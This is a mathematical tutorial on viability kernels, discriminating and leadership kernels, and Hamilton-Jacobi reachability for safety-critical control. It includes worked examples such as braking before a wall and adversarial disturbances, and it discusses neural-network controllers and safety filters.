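# Viability kernels, discriminating kernels and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

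## What does it mean for a state to be safe for ever?

A viability kernel is the set of starting states from which a controlled system can obey a constraint for ever. The constraint might be to stay on a race track, to keep two aircraft a minimum distance apart or to stay within the number of intensive-care beds available in an epidemic. Viability theory treats the kernel as a set and works with the velocities available at each point. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats it as the region where a value function is at most zero. The two descriptions agree mathematically under suitable conditions, but they lead to different algorithms, with different guarantees about which side of the true boundary an error falls on. Those guarantees matter to anyone who relies on the answer without a time limit.

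### States, inputs and constraints

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system's present condition. For a simple car, these are two position coordinates, the heading, the speed and the turn rate. The control u is the input that a person or program chooses to keep the system safe, here the acceleration and the change in turn rate. The disturbance d is an input that the controller does not choose, such as wind or the difference between a model and the real machine. The law of motion x' = f(x, u, d) gives the velocity of the state, and a starting state and the input signals produce a trajectory x(t).

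The constraint set K is the closed set of permitted states, written as the states where a function g is at most zero. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a car on a race track as an example. There, K contains the states in which the car is inside the track, its speed is between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and its turn rate is within fixed bounds.

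Leave the disturbance out for now (with one present, the relevant set is the discriminating kernel, which the controller can hold against it). Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, defines two sets over a horizon T, and they differ in a single word:

- Viability kernel, Viab(K, T): the states from which **some** control signal keeps x(t) in K for all t from 0 to T.
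- Invariance kernel, Inv(K, T): the states from which **every** admissible control signal keeps x(t) in K for all t from 0 to T.

The infinite-horizon versions, Viab(K) and Inv(K), replace "from 0 to T" by "from 0 onwards". Unless a horizon appears, "kernel" means the infinite one.

If a competent controller chooses the input, a state is safe when at least some future from it stays safe, but if nobody can count on the input, every future must stay safe. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, point out that the two definitions give the same set of safe states when the system is deterministic, meaning that each starting state has exactly one future.

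A trajectory that starts in the infinite-horizon kernel and stays in K for ever also stays in the kernel. From any point along it, the rest of the trajectory stays in K for ever, so that point is in the kernel too. A set is viable if, from each of its states, some control keeps the trajectory in the set. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) uses the argument above to show that the kernel is the largest viable set inside K. Wang and colleagues call any viable subset of K a safe set, and the kernel the maximal safe set. Mitchell notes that the kernel is also called the "control invariant set", but avoids that name because it is easily confused with the invariance kernel.

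### Permitted but doomed

A one-dimensional system shows most of what can go wrong. Let the state x have velocity x + u, where the control u ranges over [-1/2, 1/2], and let K = [-1, 1]. With u = 0, a nonzero state moves away from zero, and it moves faster the further out it is. The control can reduce this outward speed by at most 1/2.

If x lies between -1/2 and 1/2, the control u = -x is admissible and makes the velocity zero, so the state can stay where it is for ever. If x is greater than 1/2, even the strongest inward control, u = -1/2, leaves a positive velocity of x - 1/2. The state then moves outwards at increasing speed and crosses 1 in finite time. By symmetry, a state that starts below -1/2 crosses -1 in finite time. The viability kernel is therefore [-1/2, 1/2], which is half of the permitted interval.

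Take x = 0.55. The state satisfies the constraint with plenty of room. Under the best possible control its trajectory is

x(t) = 0.5 + 0.05 e^t,

which reaches 1 when e^t = 10, at about t = 2.3. Any other control gets there sooner.

The invariance kernel of the same system is empty. The constant input u = 1/2 drives the trajectory out of K on the right from any state above -1/2, and u = -1/2 drives it out on the left from any state below 1/2. Every state in K meets at least one of these conditions. Over a short horizon, some states stay in K under every input. At T = 0.5 they fill roughly [-0.41, 0.41]. This interval shrinks to the single point 0 at T = ln 3, about 1.1, and the set is empty for longer horizons.

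States like 0.55 occur in models of real systems. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) computes the kernel for a lake beside a farm. Outside the kernel, even the most severe control fails, and either the lake becomes eutrophic (choked by excess nutrients) or the farming becomes unsustainable. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) makes the same distinction for systems that move step by step, where an action can avoid immediate failure but still lead to a state from which every continuation fails. In collision avoidance, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) describes states that "may already be doomed". It computes what engineers now usually call the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which nothing can prevent entry into the unsafe set within the horizon.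 This tube is the complement of Viab(K, T).

### Why a longer look ahead does not settle it

The obvious safety check simulates or optimises over a fixed horizon T and accepts a state if some control avoids a violation over that horizon. In the running example, it accepts x exactly when |x| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 e^(-T). This interval always strictly contains the kernel, so it is an outer approximation. It is not sound, because a sound computed safe set contains only states that are truly safe.

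A finite-horizon answer overestimates the kernel by an amount that depends on the speed of the dynamics. Suppose the velocity is 0.01(x + u), the same system slowed down a hundredfold. The kernel does not change, because slowing the system alters no trajectory's path, but the finite-horizon answers change a great deal.

| Horizon T | Largest accepted x, velocity x + u | Largest accepted x, velocity 0.01(x + u) |
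|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.50002 | 0.952 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A horizon of 10 is as good as infinite for the fast system and close to useless for the slow one. The engineer cannot tell from the horizon alone which case applies.

Repeating the check as the system runs does not fix this. With T = 2, the check accepts the state 0.55. Even under the best control, the state passes 0.568 about 0.3 time units later and fails the check. No control could have kept it safe for ever, even from the start. Unlike the infinite-horizon kernel, the finite-horizon kernel can contain states from which every trajectory leaves it.

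Finite-horizon safe sets do converge to the infinite-horizon kernel from outside. Wang and Zhang (2026) prove this for discrete-time systems in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They start with the set K of all permitted states and repeatedly delete those from which no action leads back into the remaining set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those that can stay safe for k steps. The sets are nested, and under mild conditions (K closed, the action set compact, the transition law continuous in a suitable sense) their intersection is the infinite-horizon kernel. Each individual set is still only an over-estimate of the kernel.

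A finite computation is enough in one case. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) observes that once the decreasing sequence of sets stops changing, its limit is the kernel. Successive sets must be exactly equal, which never happens in the running example. Near-equality is poor evidence of convergence. For the slow system, going from T = 10 to T = 11 moves the boundary by less than 0.005, but the true boundary is still 0.45 away. Wang and Zhang's program stops when the share of held-out states that pass has stayed almost constant for long enough, or after a maximum number of rounds. This stopping rule is reasonable, but such a plateau does not prove that the remaining states are safe for ever.

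A physical system keeps moving between the instants at which a computer samples it, and Mitchell warns that checking only those instants may miss violations in between.

### The value function and its sign

The value function V replaces the yes-or-no question by a number. For each starting state, take the worst value of g along the trajectory, and let the controller make that worst value as small as it can:

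V(x) = the infimum over control signals u of the supremum over t of g(x(t)).

In the running example, g(x) = |x| - 1. From x = 0.55, the best trajectory over a horizon of 1 ends at about 0.636, so V is about -0.36. Over a horizon of 3, it ends at about 1.50, so V is about +0.50. V changes sign at the horizon where the trajectory can no longer stay inside K. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the converged function, the limit of V as the horizon grows, because it contains the infinite-time information. Wang and colleagues remark that this limit exists for many systems of interest.

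A level-set method computes V on a grid of points. It represents a set as the region where a function is below some level, and finds the function by solving a partial differential equation numerically. The boundary of the set can therefore run between grid points. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively in one to three dimensions, and found four or five slow but feasible.

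From here on, a state is safe where V is **at most zero**. Many papers use the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues let the controller maximise the smallest safety margin, so their safe set is where V is at least zero. Mitchell and colleagues describe the unsafe target with a function like g, so their unsafe region is where V is at most zero. Multiplying V by -1 converts between the conventions, but it also changes whether an overestimate or an underestimate of V is harmless. *ConDR* (2026), a method that trains a neural network to represent V, is designed to learn a function that lies below the true one. This is cautious in its convention, where the unsafe tube is the region at or below zero, because the learned tube comes out too large. In the convention used here, a function that is too low would classify some unsafe states as safe.

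### Where the two descriptions came from

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the first necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions of a differential equation to stay in a closed set. The condition uses only the velocities, so it can be checked without solving the equation, and several other mathematicians later found it independently. Aubin and colleagues date viability theory to 1976 and describe it as a mathematical version of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became a differential inclusion, which gives each state a set of possible velocities instead of one, and necessity became the requirement that x(t) stay in K. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, had in mind economies and living systems, which in their view do not optimise anything but must remain "alive" within binding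 constraints. A control system can also be written as a differential inclusion, without naming the control, by giving each state the set of velocities that all admissible controls can produce. In the running example the inclusion is x' ∈ [x - 1/2, x + 1/2].

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grew out of differential games, especially Rufus Isaacs's calculations of the positions from which a pursuer can catch an evader. In safety problems, the controller takes the role of the evader and the disturbance takes that of the pursuer. Researchers connected this work to viability theory early on. Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, applied the set-based algorithm to optimal control, and Mitchell and colleagues described discriminating kernels as an equivalent formulation of their reachable sets. They reported that, as of 2005, viability schemes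 could guarantee an over- or under-approximation, which numerical Hamilton-Jacobi schemes could not, but that the Hamilton-Jacobi schemes located the boundary more finely than the grid spacing.

### Three places for a neural network

A network can be the **controller**. It then maps each state to one control, so without a disturbance each state has only one trajectory, and "some trajectory stays safe" means the same as "every trajectory stays safe". A state in the viability kernel can still be unsafe under that network. For example, a safe control exists at x = 0.45, but a network that outputs -0.4 there produces a velocity of +0.05. If its control stays that weak, the state drifts past 1/2, where no control can keep it safe. One remedy is a safety filter, which Wang and colleagues describe as a monitor that replaces the proposed control with a fallback whenever the proposed control would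 jeopardise safety. The filter needs a safe set to determine when to do this.

A network can also serve as the **model of the plant**, the system under control, when nobody has equations for it. A kernel computed from that model may be correct for the model but wrong for the plant. If training yields the velocity 0.9x + u instead of x + u, the computed kernel extends to 0.5/0.9, about 0.556, and x = 0.55 wrongly counts as safe.

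The network can also be the **computed safe set**, storing V or whether each state is safe when a grid would be too large. *ConDR* stores V. Wang and Zhang train classifiers on recorded transitions and need no model of the dynamics. The damage here comes from approximation error near the boundary, which testing may not expose. Suppose the learned boundary is at 0.56. Every state the network accepts, including 0.55, can then stay inside K for at least 2.1 time units under the best control, so a two-unit test with that control records no violation.

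## How can one tell from the velocities that a set can be held?

Viability theory uses velocities to test whether a state can be kept in a closed set forever, which a simulation of finite length cannot show. The test is whether, at every state in the set, some available velocity points into the set or along its edge. If so, then under fairly mild conditions some control keeps the state in the set forever.

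### From controls to velocities

Let U be the set of admissible controls, and leave the disturbance out until the next section. Written as a differential inclusion, the control system is x' ∈ F(x), with the velocity sets

F(x) = {f(x, u) : u in U}.

Two control systems with the same F have the same trajectories and therefore the same kernels, whatever their inputs mean physically.

A trajectory of the inclusion is a continuous path that is the integral of its velocity, which lies in F(x(t)) at almost every instant. Aubin and Cellina explain why the definition says "almost" with a system whose velocity can only be -1 or +1. From 0, only the paths x = t and x = -t have a continuous velocity, so requiring continuity would rule out any controller that switches. Translating the control system into an inclusion loses nothing when f is continuous and U is compact (closed and bounded), because each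 trajectory then comes from some control signal u(t), although the signal may jump often.

### Tangents and normals for sets with corners

"Into the set or along its edge" needs a definition that also works at corners. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi independently supplied one in the early 1930s, the contingent cone T_K(x). A direction v belongs to it when

lim inf of dist(x + hv, K) / h = 0 as h shrinks to 0 from above.

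A short step along v may therefore land outside K, but only by a distance that is small compared with the step. The cone consists of the directions that K fills when one zooms in on x until the picture stops changing. At an interior point of K, the cone contains every direction. On a smooth edge it is a half-plane, including the directions along the edge, and at the corner of a square it is a quarter-plane. If K is a single point, the cone contains only the zero vector.

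If a trajectory stays in K and has velocity v at x, then v must lie in T_K(x), because the trajectory's position after a short time h is in K and differs from x + hv by much less than h. The cone therefore gives a necessary condition for staying in K, which is also sufficient by the viability theorem.

Calculations are often easier with vectors that point out of the set. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, call n a proximal normal to K at x when the distance from x + n to K equals the length of n, which means that x is a nearest point of K to x + n. If a ball outside K touches K at x, the arrow from x to the centre of the ball is a proximal normal. A smooth edge has one such direction at each point. At the corner of a square, many balls fit and the normals form a fan. At the notch of a heart shape,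 no ball can reach the point, so the only normal is zero. *Dynamic Programming Principle and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation for Optimal Control Problems with Uncertainty* (2024) also counts every positive multiple of such a vector as a normal, which does not change the sign of a scalar product.

Without an opponent, the condition of Cardaliaguet and colleagues becomes: for every x in K and every proximal normal n at x,

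the minimum of ⟨n, v⟩ over v in F(x) is at most 0.

The product ⟨n, v⟩ measures how fast the state moves outwards. Where g is smooth and has a nonzero gradient on the edge of K, that gradient is an outward normal, and with n equal to it, the product is the rate at which g increases.

The notch shows why the condition must hold at every point. Let K be the region y ≤ |x| in the plane, and let the only velocity be (0, 1). K has no nonzero normal at the origin, so the condition holds trivially there, yet the state leaves K at once. The condition fails at the neighbouring edge points (a, a) with a > 0, where (-1, 1) is an outward normal and its inner product with the velocity is 1. Aubin and Frankowska (1990), in *Partial Differential Inclusions Governing Feedback Controls*, prove that the cone test and a test with a slightly wider class of normals are equivalent over all of K, though they can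 disagree at a single point, provided that F meets the continuity and convexity conditions below.

### The viability theorem

The theorem has four hypotheses:

- K is closed.
- F(x) is nonempty, compact and convex for every x. Convex means that the set contains the whole segment between any two of its velocities.
- F is upper semicontinuous: close to x, the velocity sets lie inside an arbitrarily small enlargement of F(x).
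- F has linear growth: no velocity at x is longer than c(|x| + 1), for some constant c.

Under these hypotheses, **from every state of K there starts a trajectory that stays in K forever if and only if F(x) and T_K(x) have a common vector at every x in K**. Control theorists often call this property "weak invariance", and use "strong invariance" when all trajectories stay in K.

Dropping any one hypothesis allows a set to pass the cone test and still lose its state.

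| Missing hypothesis | Set and velocities | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| K closed | K = (-1, 1), velocity 1 | Every point is interior, so every direction passes, but the state reaches 1 |
| Upper semicontinuity | K = [0, 1], velocity +1 at 0 and -1 elsewhere | No trajectory at all starts from 0 |
| Linear growth | K = [0, ∞), velocity x² | The trajectory from 1 goes to infinity at t = 1 |
| Convexity | K = the unit disc, velocities (1, 0) and (-1, 0) | From (0, 1), either velocity leaves the disc |

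The second case resembles a controller that switches abruptly on a boundary. Aubin and Cellina repair such discontinuities by enlarging the velocity set at the jump. Here the set at 0 becomes [-1, 1], which contains zero velocity, so the state can stay at 0.

The theorem can be applied without computing trajectories because its proof constructs them in general. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) gives the construction for systems with one velocity per state. Each step follows the velocity for a duration h, then moves to the nearest point of K if it has landed outside. Suppose a state circles the edge of the unit disc at speed 1. With h = 0.01, each step lands about 0.00005 outside, so the 100 corrections in one time unit add up to about 0.005. With h = 0.001, they add up to about 0.0005. As h shrinks, the total correction tends to zero, and the paths have a limit that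 obeys the law of motion and lies in K. The growth bound prevents this limit from escaping to infinity in finite time.

Applying the theorem only requires comparing F(x) with the shape of K at each point. On paper, one formula often covers the whole edge. A computer can check only finitely many points, so it has to account for the gaps between them, which causes much of the difficulty in later sections.

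### Why convexity matters

Let -1 and +1 be the only available velocities, and let K = {0}. The contingent cone at 0 contains only the zero vector, which is not an available velocity, so the state cannot stay in K. But it can stay in [0, ε] if it keeps alternating between moving right for a time ε and moving left for a time ε. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (2026) calls a path ρ-viable if its distance from K never exceeds ρ, so this path is ε-viable.

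As ε shrinks, the zigzags converge to the path that rests at 0, whose velocity is the average of -1 and +1. A convex velocity set already contains such averages. For sets that are not convex, Aubin and Cellina state the relaxation theorem of Filippov and Ważewski. If the velocity sets are compact and vary at most in proportion to the distance between states, then for every ε > 0, any trajectory that uses averaged velocities has a true trajectory within ε of it over a bounded time interval.

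The test with normals gives the wrong result here. At K = {0}, both +1 and -1 are proximal normals. For each of them, one of the two velocities gives a product of -1, so {0} passes. A linear product has the same minimum over two points as over the segment between them, so normals cannot distinguish F from its convex hull. Without convexity, a set may pass even though the controller can only keep the state near it, not in it.

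A vehicle that hovers around the limit repeatedly crosses it by a small amount. The usual remedy is to hold a slightly smaller set. The set of available velocities is convex when U is convex and the control enters the velocity linearly, as an acceleration does. It is generally not convex for an on-off heater or for a program that picks from a short list of actions.

### Why a largest viable set exists

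The states that can stay in K for ever form its largest viable subset, as the previous section explained, though this subset may be empty. We still need to prove that the subset is closed, since the theorem applies only to closed sets.

If states x1, x2, ... can each stay in K forever and converge to x, then x can stay in K forever too. Linear growth bounds their trajectories uniformly on any finite time interval, so some subsequence of the trajectories converges. The limit is a trajectory of the same inclusion by upper semicontinuity and convexity, and it stays in K because K is closed. The states that can stay in K forever therefore form a closed set, which is the largest closed viable subset of K. Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced this subset as the viability kernel at a meeting in 1985, as Aubin and Frankowska recall in their 1995 paper. *Collective management of environmental commons with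 multiple usages* uses the same result for its lake and farm.

The disc from the table shows that the argument fails without convexity. If the state can move only left or right at speed 1, it can move back and forth forever along any horizontal chord of positive length. At the top and bottom points the chord has no length, so the state must leave the disc. The states that can stay therefore form the disc without those two points, which is not a closed set. Cutting a thin cap off the top and bottom leaves a closed viable set, but cutting thinner caps always leaves a larger one, so there is no largest closed viable set.

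This existence proof does not locate the kernel. One can approximate the kernel by removing failing points from K, as a later section explains, or guess its shape and check the guess.

### Braking before a wall

A vehicle on a straight line has position p, speed v and an acceleration u between -1 and 1. There is a wall at p = 1, so K is the half-plane p ≤ 1. The laws of motion are p' = v and v' = u, so F(p, v) is the set of vectors (v, u) with u in [-1, 1]. This set is a segment, hence convex and compact, and the other hypotheses also hold.

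K itself fails the test. At the edge point (1, v), the outward normal is (1, 0), and its product with (v, u) is v. If v is positive, no choice of u can make this product zero or negative.

Full braking from a speed v > 0 takes a time v and covers a distance v²/2. This suggests the set

S = {(p, v) : p + max(v, 0)²/2 ≤ 1}.

Its edge has a straight part, where p = 1 and v ≤ 0, and a curved part, where p = 1 - v²/2 and v > 0. On the straight part the normal is (1, 0) and the product is v, which is at most zero whatever the control. On the curved part the gradient of p + v²/2 gives the normal (1, v), and

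⟨(1, v), (v, u)⟩ = v + vu = v(1 + u).

Full braking, u = -1, makes this zero. Any other control makes it positive. Every edge point passes, so S is viable.

S is also the largest viable set in K. At any state of K outside S, the speed is positive and E = p + v²/2 is greater than 1. While the vehicle moves forward, E changes at the rate v(1 + u), which is never negative, so E stays above 1. If the vehicle stops, it stops at p = E, beyond the wall. If it never stops, its speed cannot fall below a fixed positive value while p ≤ 1, so it hits the wall in finite time. For example, at speed 1, a vehicle at p = 0.4 can stop at 0.9 and one at 0.5 can stop exactly at the wall, but one at 0.6 cannot stop before 1.1.

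*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example with an arbitrary maximum deceleration a, where the stopping distance is v²/(2a). It also describes a common shortcut in designing safety filters, which is to treat the speed as the control. The whole half-plane p ≤ 1 is then viable, because the controller can set v = 0 at the wall. But changing speed instantly would require infinite force, so the shortcut wrongly counts every state between the parabola and the wall as safe.

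Passing the test does not make a set the largest one. Turriff and Broucke, in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, compute a mirrored parabola for a system with the constraint x1 ≥ 0 and the laws

x1' = x2, x2' = -1.5 x1² x2 + (1 + 1.5 x1² x2)u.

The constant control u = 1 gives x2' = 1, as in the braking example, and holds the set x1 ≥ x2²/2 for x2 ≤ 0. At the edge point (1, -√2), the product of its velocity with the outward normal is zero. But u = -1 gives 2√2 - 6, about -3.2, so it moves the state into the set. A state just outside the parabola could therefore use u = -1 to enter the set and then switch to u = 1. The set bounded by the parabola is correct for controllers that never switch, but too small for those that can. In the braking example, no control gives a negative product on the curve, so no state can cross it inwards.

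### Which controls are safe

The calculation on the edge also identifies the controls that work there. For a viable set S, the regulation map is

R(x) = {u in U : f(x, u) ∈ T_S(x)}.

In the interior of S the cone contains every direction, so R(x) is all of U. On the braking curve, R(x) contains only u = -1. In the earlier example with velocity x + u and kernel [-1/2, 1/2], R(1/2) contains only -1/2, but every admissible control is allowed just inside that boundary. Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, give the regulation law that the controls that produce viable trajectories satisfy u(t) ∈ R(x(t)) for almost all t.

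The condition has to hold along the whole path. At p = 1 and v = 0, the vehicle is stopped at the wall. The normal is (1, 0) and the velocity is (0, u), so every u satisfies the condition, including full acceleration. But holding u = 1 for any length of time takes the vehicle through the wall. A digital controller that checks R only when it samples the state, and holds its output between samples, therefore needs a margin.

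A related difficulty arises when actuators cannot jump. In an economic example of Aubin and Frankowska, consumption x follows x' = ax - u, where u ≥ 0 is a price that slows it down, and x must stay in [0, b]. Any price is allowed inside the interval, but at x = b the price must be at least ab, so a price still at zero there would have to jump. Aubin and Frankowska limit the price's rate of change to c, treat the price as part of the state and recompute the kernel. With a = b = c = 1, a price of zero must start rising by the time x reaches 1 - 1/e, about 0.63. Their "inertia principle" is to keep the control constant as long as this remains viable, then change it as slowly as possible.

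A safety filter can follow a similar rule and leave the proposed control unchanged until the state reaches the edge of the filter's safe set. How soon it intervenes then depends on how much of the kernel that set covers. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) tests two filters on the braking system with the wall at p = 0 and a primary controller that always accelerates towards it. The older filter relies on full braking to bring the vehicle into the terminal set p ≤ -2 - (v + 1)²/2 within two seconds. The equations of motion show that this works exactly when p + (v + 1)²/2 ≤ 0. A vehicle at rest 0.4 from the wall is in the kernel but fails this condition. In the simulation, the older filter begins changing the input early, whereas the new one, which uses a computed reachable set, leaves it unchanged for longer.

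A controller that assigns one control to each state, as a neural network does, can be checked in the same way. If its output varies continuously and lies in R(x) at every x in S, the theorem applies to the resulting system, which has one velocity per state. If the velocities at any two states also differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states, each starting state in S has only one trajectory, and that trajectory stays in S. Continuity also solves the problem at the wall, because a controller that brakes fully everywhere else on the curve must also brake fully at the curve's end point.

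On the edge of the kernel, though, R may contain a single value, and a trained network will rarely produce it exactly. A smaller viable set leaves room for error. For the velocity x + u, the interval [-0.45, 0.45] allows any control from -0.5 to -0.45 at its right end. For the vehicle, the set p + max(v, 0)²/1.6 ≤ 1 requires a deceleration of 0.8 on its curved edge, so any deceleration from 0.8 to 1 keeps the vehicle in the set.

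## What changes when a disturbance works against the controller?

With a disturbance present, a state is safe only if the controller can keep it in K whatever values the disturbance takes. Which states are safe can depend on the information available to the controller when it acts. The discriminating kernel is the largest closed subset of K in which the controller can keep the state if it may react to the disturbance's current value. The leadership kernel is the counterpart for a controller that must choose its control before that value is available. The two kernels coincide when the disturbance simply adds to the velocity, but they can differ completely when it interacts with the control.

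### Holding a set against every disturbance

Cardaliaguet and colleagues describe a game between two players. Victor, here the controller, wants the state to remain in K forever. Ursule, an imagined opponent who chooses the disturbance d from a compact set D, wants the state to reach an open target, everything outside K.

Fix one value of d. The velocities that the controller can then produce at x form the set

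F(x, d) = {f(x, u, d) : u in U}.

A closed set S is a discriminating domain if, for every x in S and every fixed d, some trajectory of x' ∈ F(x, d) starts at x and stays in S for ever. In other words, S is viable for each fixed disturbance value. The viability theorem turns this into a test on velocities: for every x in S, every proximal normal n at x and every d in D, some control u must give ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0. As a formula,

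sup over d of inf over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0.

The control may depend on the disturbance d. The sets F(x, d) must be convex, but the set of disturbances need not be, so d may jump between two isolated values. Every closed set K contains a largest discriminating domain, possibly empty, called the discriminating kernel. For a linear system with a convex set of controls, results by Cardaliaguet and colleagues imply that the discriminating kernel of a convex K is convex.

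A definition that mentions only constant disturbances is enough to handle gusts of wind, because the trajectory has to stay in S and not merely in K. When the disturbance jumps to a new value, the state is still in S, where a suitable trajectory exists for the new value too.

The difference matters for a weight on a spring. Let its position be p and its acceleration -p + u + d, with |u| ≤ 0.1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, and let K be the states with |p| ≤ 2. Suppose the weight starts at rest at p = 0. If d is constant and the controller does nothing, the weight swings between 0 and 2d, so it never gets further than 1 from the centre. But if an opponent always pushes as hard as possible in the direction of motion, the net push in that direction is at least 0.4, whatever the controller does. Each swing then ends at least 0.8 further out than the last, and the third passes 2. The same strategy eventually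 drives the weight out of K from every other starting state, so the discriminating kernel is empty. An engineer who simulated the weight from rest, with a random constant disturbance in each run, would see no failures.

### The two running examples with a disturbance

With a disturbance |d| ≤ 0.1, the velocity in the one-dimensional example becomes x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1/2 and K = [-1, 1] as before. At the right end b of an interval [-b, b], the normal is 1, the worst disturbance is +0.1 and the best control is -1/2. The test therefore requires b - 0.4 ≤ 0, and the discriminating kernel is [-0.4, 0.4]. The starting point 0.45 was safe before, but if the opponent keeps d at 0.1, the state follows 0.4 + 0.05e^t even under full inward control and reaches 1 after about 2.5 time units.

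For the vehicle approaching a wall at p = 1, let the acceleration be u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5. The controller can now count on a deceleration of only 0.5, which doubles the stopping distance from v²/2 to v². This suggests the set

S = {(p, v) : p + max(v, 0)² ≤ 1}.

On its curved edge the outward normal is (1, 2v), and

⟨(1, 2v), (v, u + d)⟩ = v + 2v(u + d).

With d = 0.5 and u = -1 this is zero, so S passes, and no larger set does. If the state is in K but outside S and an opponent holds d at 0.5, p + v² changes at the rate 2v(1 + u). This rate is never negative while the vehicle moves forward, so the argument from the undisturbed case still applies. Without the disturbance, a vehicle at p = 0.4 with speed 1 could stop at p = 0.9. Against the worst disturbance, it could not stop before p = 1.4.

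As Mitchell points out, the same analysis applies to bounded model error. The learned model in the first section has velocity 0.9x + u instead of x + u, so its error is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size within K. Adding a disturbance d with |d| ≤ 0.1 to the learned model therefore accounts for the error. The discriminating kernel of the resulting model, 0.9x + u + d, ends at 0.4/0.9, about 0.444, and every state in it is also safe for the real plant. This guarantee depends on the bound of 0.1, which in practice someone has to establish.

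### When the controller must commit first

In both examples, full inward control works at the edge against every disturbance, so the controller gains nothing by seeing d. That is not always so. Plaskacz (2003), in *Value Functions in Control Systems and Differential Games*, gives the condition for a controller that chooses first. For a set S that does not change with time, it says that at every x in S and for every normal n there is a control u such that ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0 for **every** d. The two operations in the formula have changed places:

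inf over u of sup over d of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0.

A closed set that passes this test is a leadership domain, and the largest one contained in K is the leadership kernel. A control that works against all disturbances also works against each one individually, so the leadership kernel lies inside the discriminating kernel.

The following system separates them as far as possible. Let the velocity be

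x' = 1/2 - (u - d)²,

with u and d both in [-1, 1], and let K be the states x ≤ 0. The controller wants the velocity to be low, so it wants u to be far from d, much as a radio operator wants to avoid a jammer's frequency.

If the controller sees d, it can choose the endpoint of [-1, 1] farther from d, at a distance of 1 + |d|. The velocity is then 1/2 - (1 + |d|)², which is at most -1/2, so the state moves left forever and the discriminating kernel is all of K. The convexity condition holds because the possible velocities form an interval for each fixed d.

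Now suppose that the opponent sees u. It can choose d = u, which makes the velocity 1/2, so a state that starts at -3 leaves K after six time units. Every nonempty closed subset of K also fails the test, because it has a rightmost point, where n = 1 is a normal and the test gives 1/2, so the leadership kernel is empty.

A neural network that assigns one control to each state is in the weaker position even if nobody observes its output directly, because an opponent who knows the network and the state can compute u and copy it. A controller that picks -1 or +1 with equal probability does much better against an opponent who cannot see the pick. The average velocity is then 1/2 - (1 + d²), which is again at most -1/2.

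### Isaacs' condition

The two tests agree whenever, for every state x and every vector n,

sup over d of inf over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ = inf over u of sup over d of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩.

This is Isaacs' condition, which additive disturbances always satisfy. If f(x, u, d) = a(x, u) + c(x, d), the product is the sum of ⟨n, a(x, u)⟩, which only the controller influences, and ⟨n, c(x, d)⟩, which only the disturbance influences. Whether the minimum or the maximum is taken first, the result is the smallest value of the first term plus the largest value of the second. The worst disturbance for a given normal does not depend on the control, so the controller gains nothing by seeing it in advance.

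The order can also make no difference when the two inputs are multiplied. If an actuator's strength is uncertain by 20 per cent, the velocity might be (1 + d)u with |d| ≤ 0.2 and |u| ≤ 1. Both orders then give -0.8|n|, because the controller pushes against n at full strength and the opponent weakens the push as much as possible. The minimax theorem covers the general case in which f is affine in each input separately and both input sets are convex.

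Convexity of the control set matters. Let the velocity be ud, where d is in [-1, 1] and the program can choose only u = -1 or u = +1. For n = 1, a program that sees d first can always make the velocity zero or negative, but one that commits before seeing d faces a velocity of up to 1. If u = 0 were also available, the program could commit to it and keep the velocity at zero whatever the disturbance. The system with (u - d)² fails for a related reason. The controller's good choices are at the two ends of its range, and the midpoint is a bad choice.

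The order in which the players choose can also affect a game's value. *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (Hochart, 2019) considers a player who tries to minimise a cost. This player can react to the opponent in the "lower game" but must commit first in the "upper game". The lower game's value is never above the upper game's, and the two are equal under Isaacs' condition. The same order of inputs appears in the Hamiltonian, the term that contains the dynamics in the next section's partial differential equation.

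### Reacting without foresight

To prove that a controller wins, one has to define how it may react to the disturbance. A nonanticipative strategy for the controller assigns a control signal u(·) to each disturbance signal d(·) so that if two disturbance signals agree up to time s, the assigned control signals also agree up to time s. The control can therefore depend on the disturbance's past and present values but not on its future ones.

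*A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) connects these strategies to the velocity test. A closed set S is a discriminating domain exactly when, from each state in S, the controller has a nonanticipative strategy that keeps the trajectory in S forever against every disturbance signal. Cardaliaguet calls this the case where Victor "has a spy".

The proof must do more than find a successful response to each disturbance signal, because two signals that agree up to some time must get responses that agree up to that time. Plaskacz expresses this condition by defining the distance between two signals as the time left between their first disagreement and the end of the game. A nonanticipative strategy is then a map from disturbance signals to responses that never increases this distance. The viability theorem shows that each disturbance signal has successful responses,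 and a selection theorem shows that one can be chosen for each signal so that the resulting map is nonanticipative.

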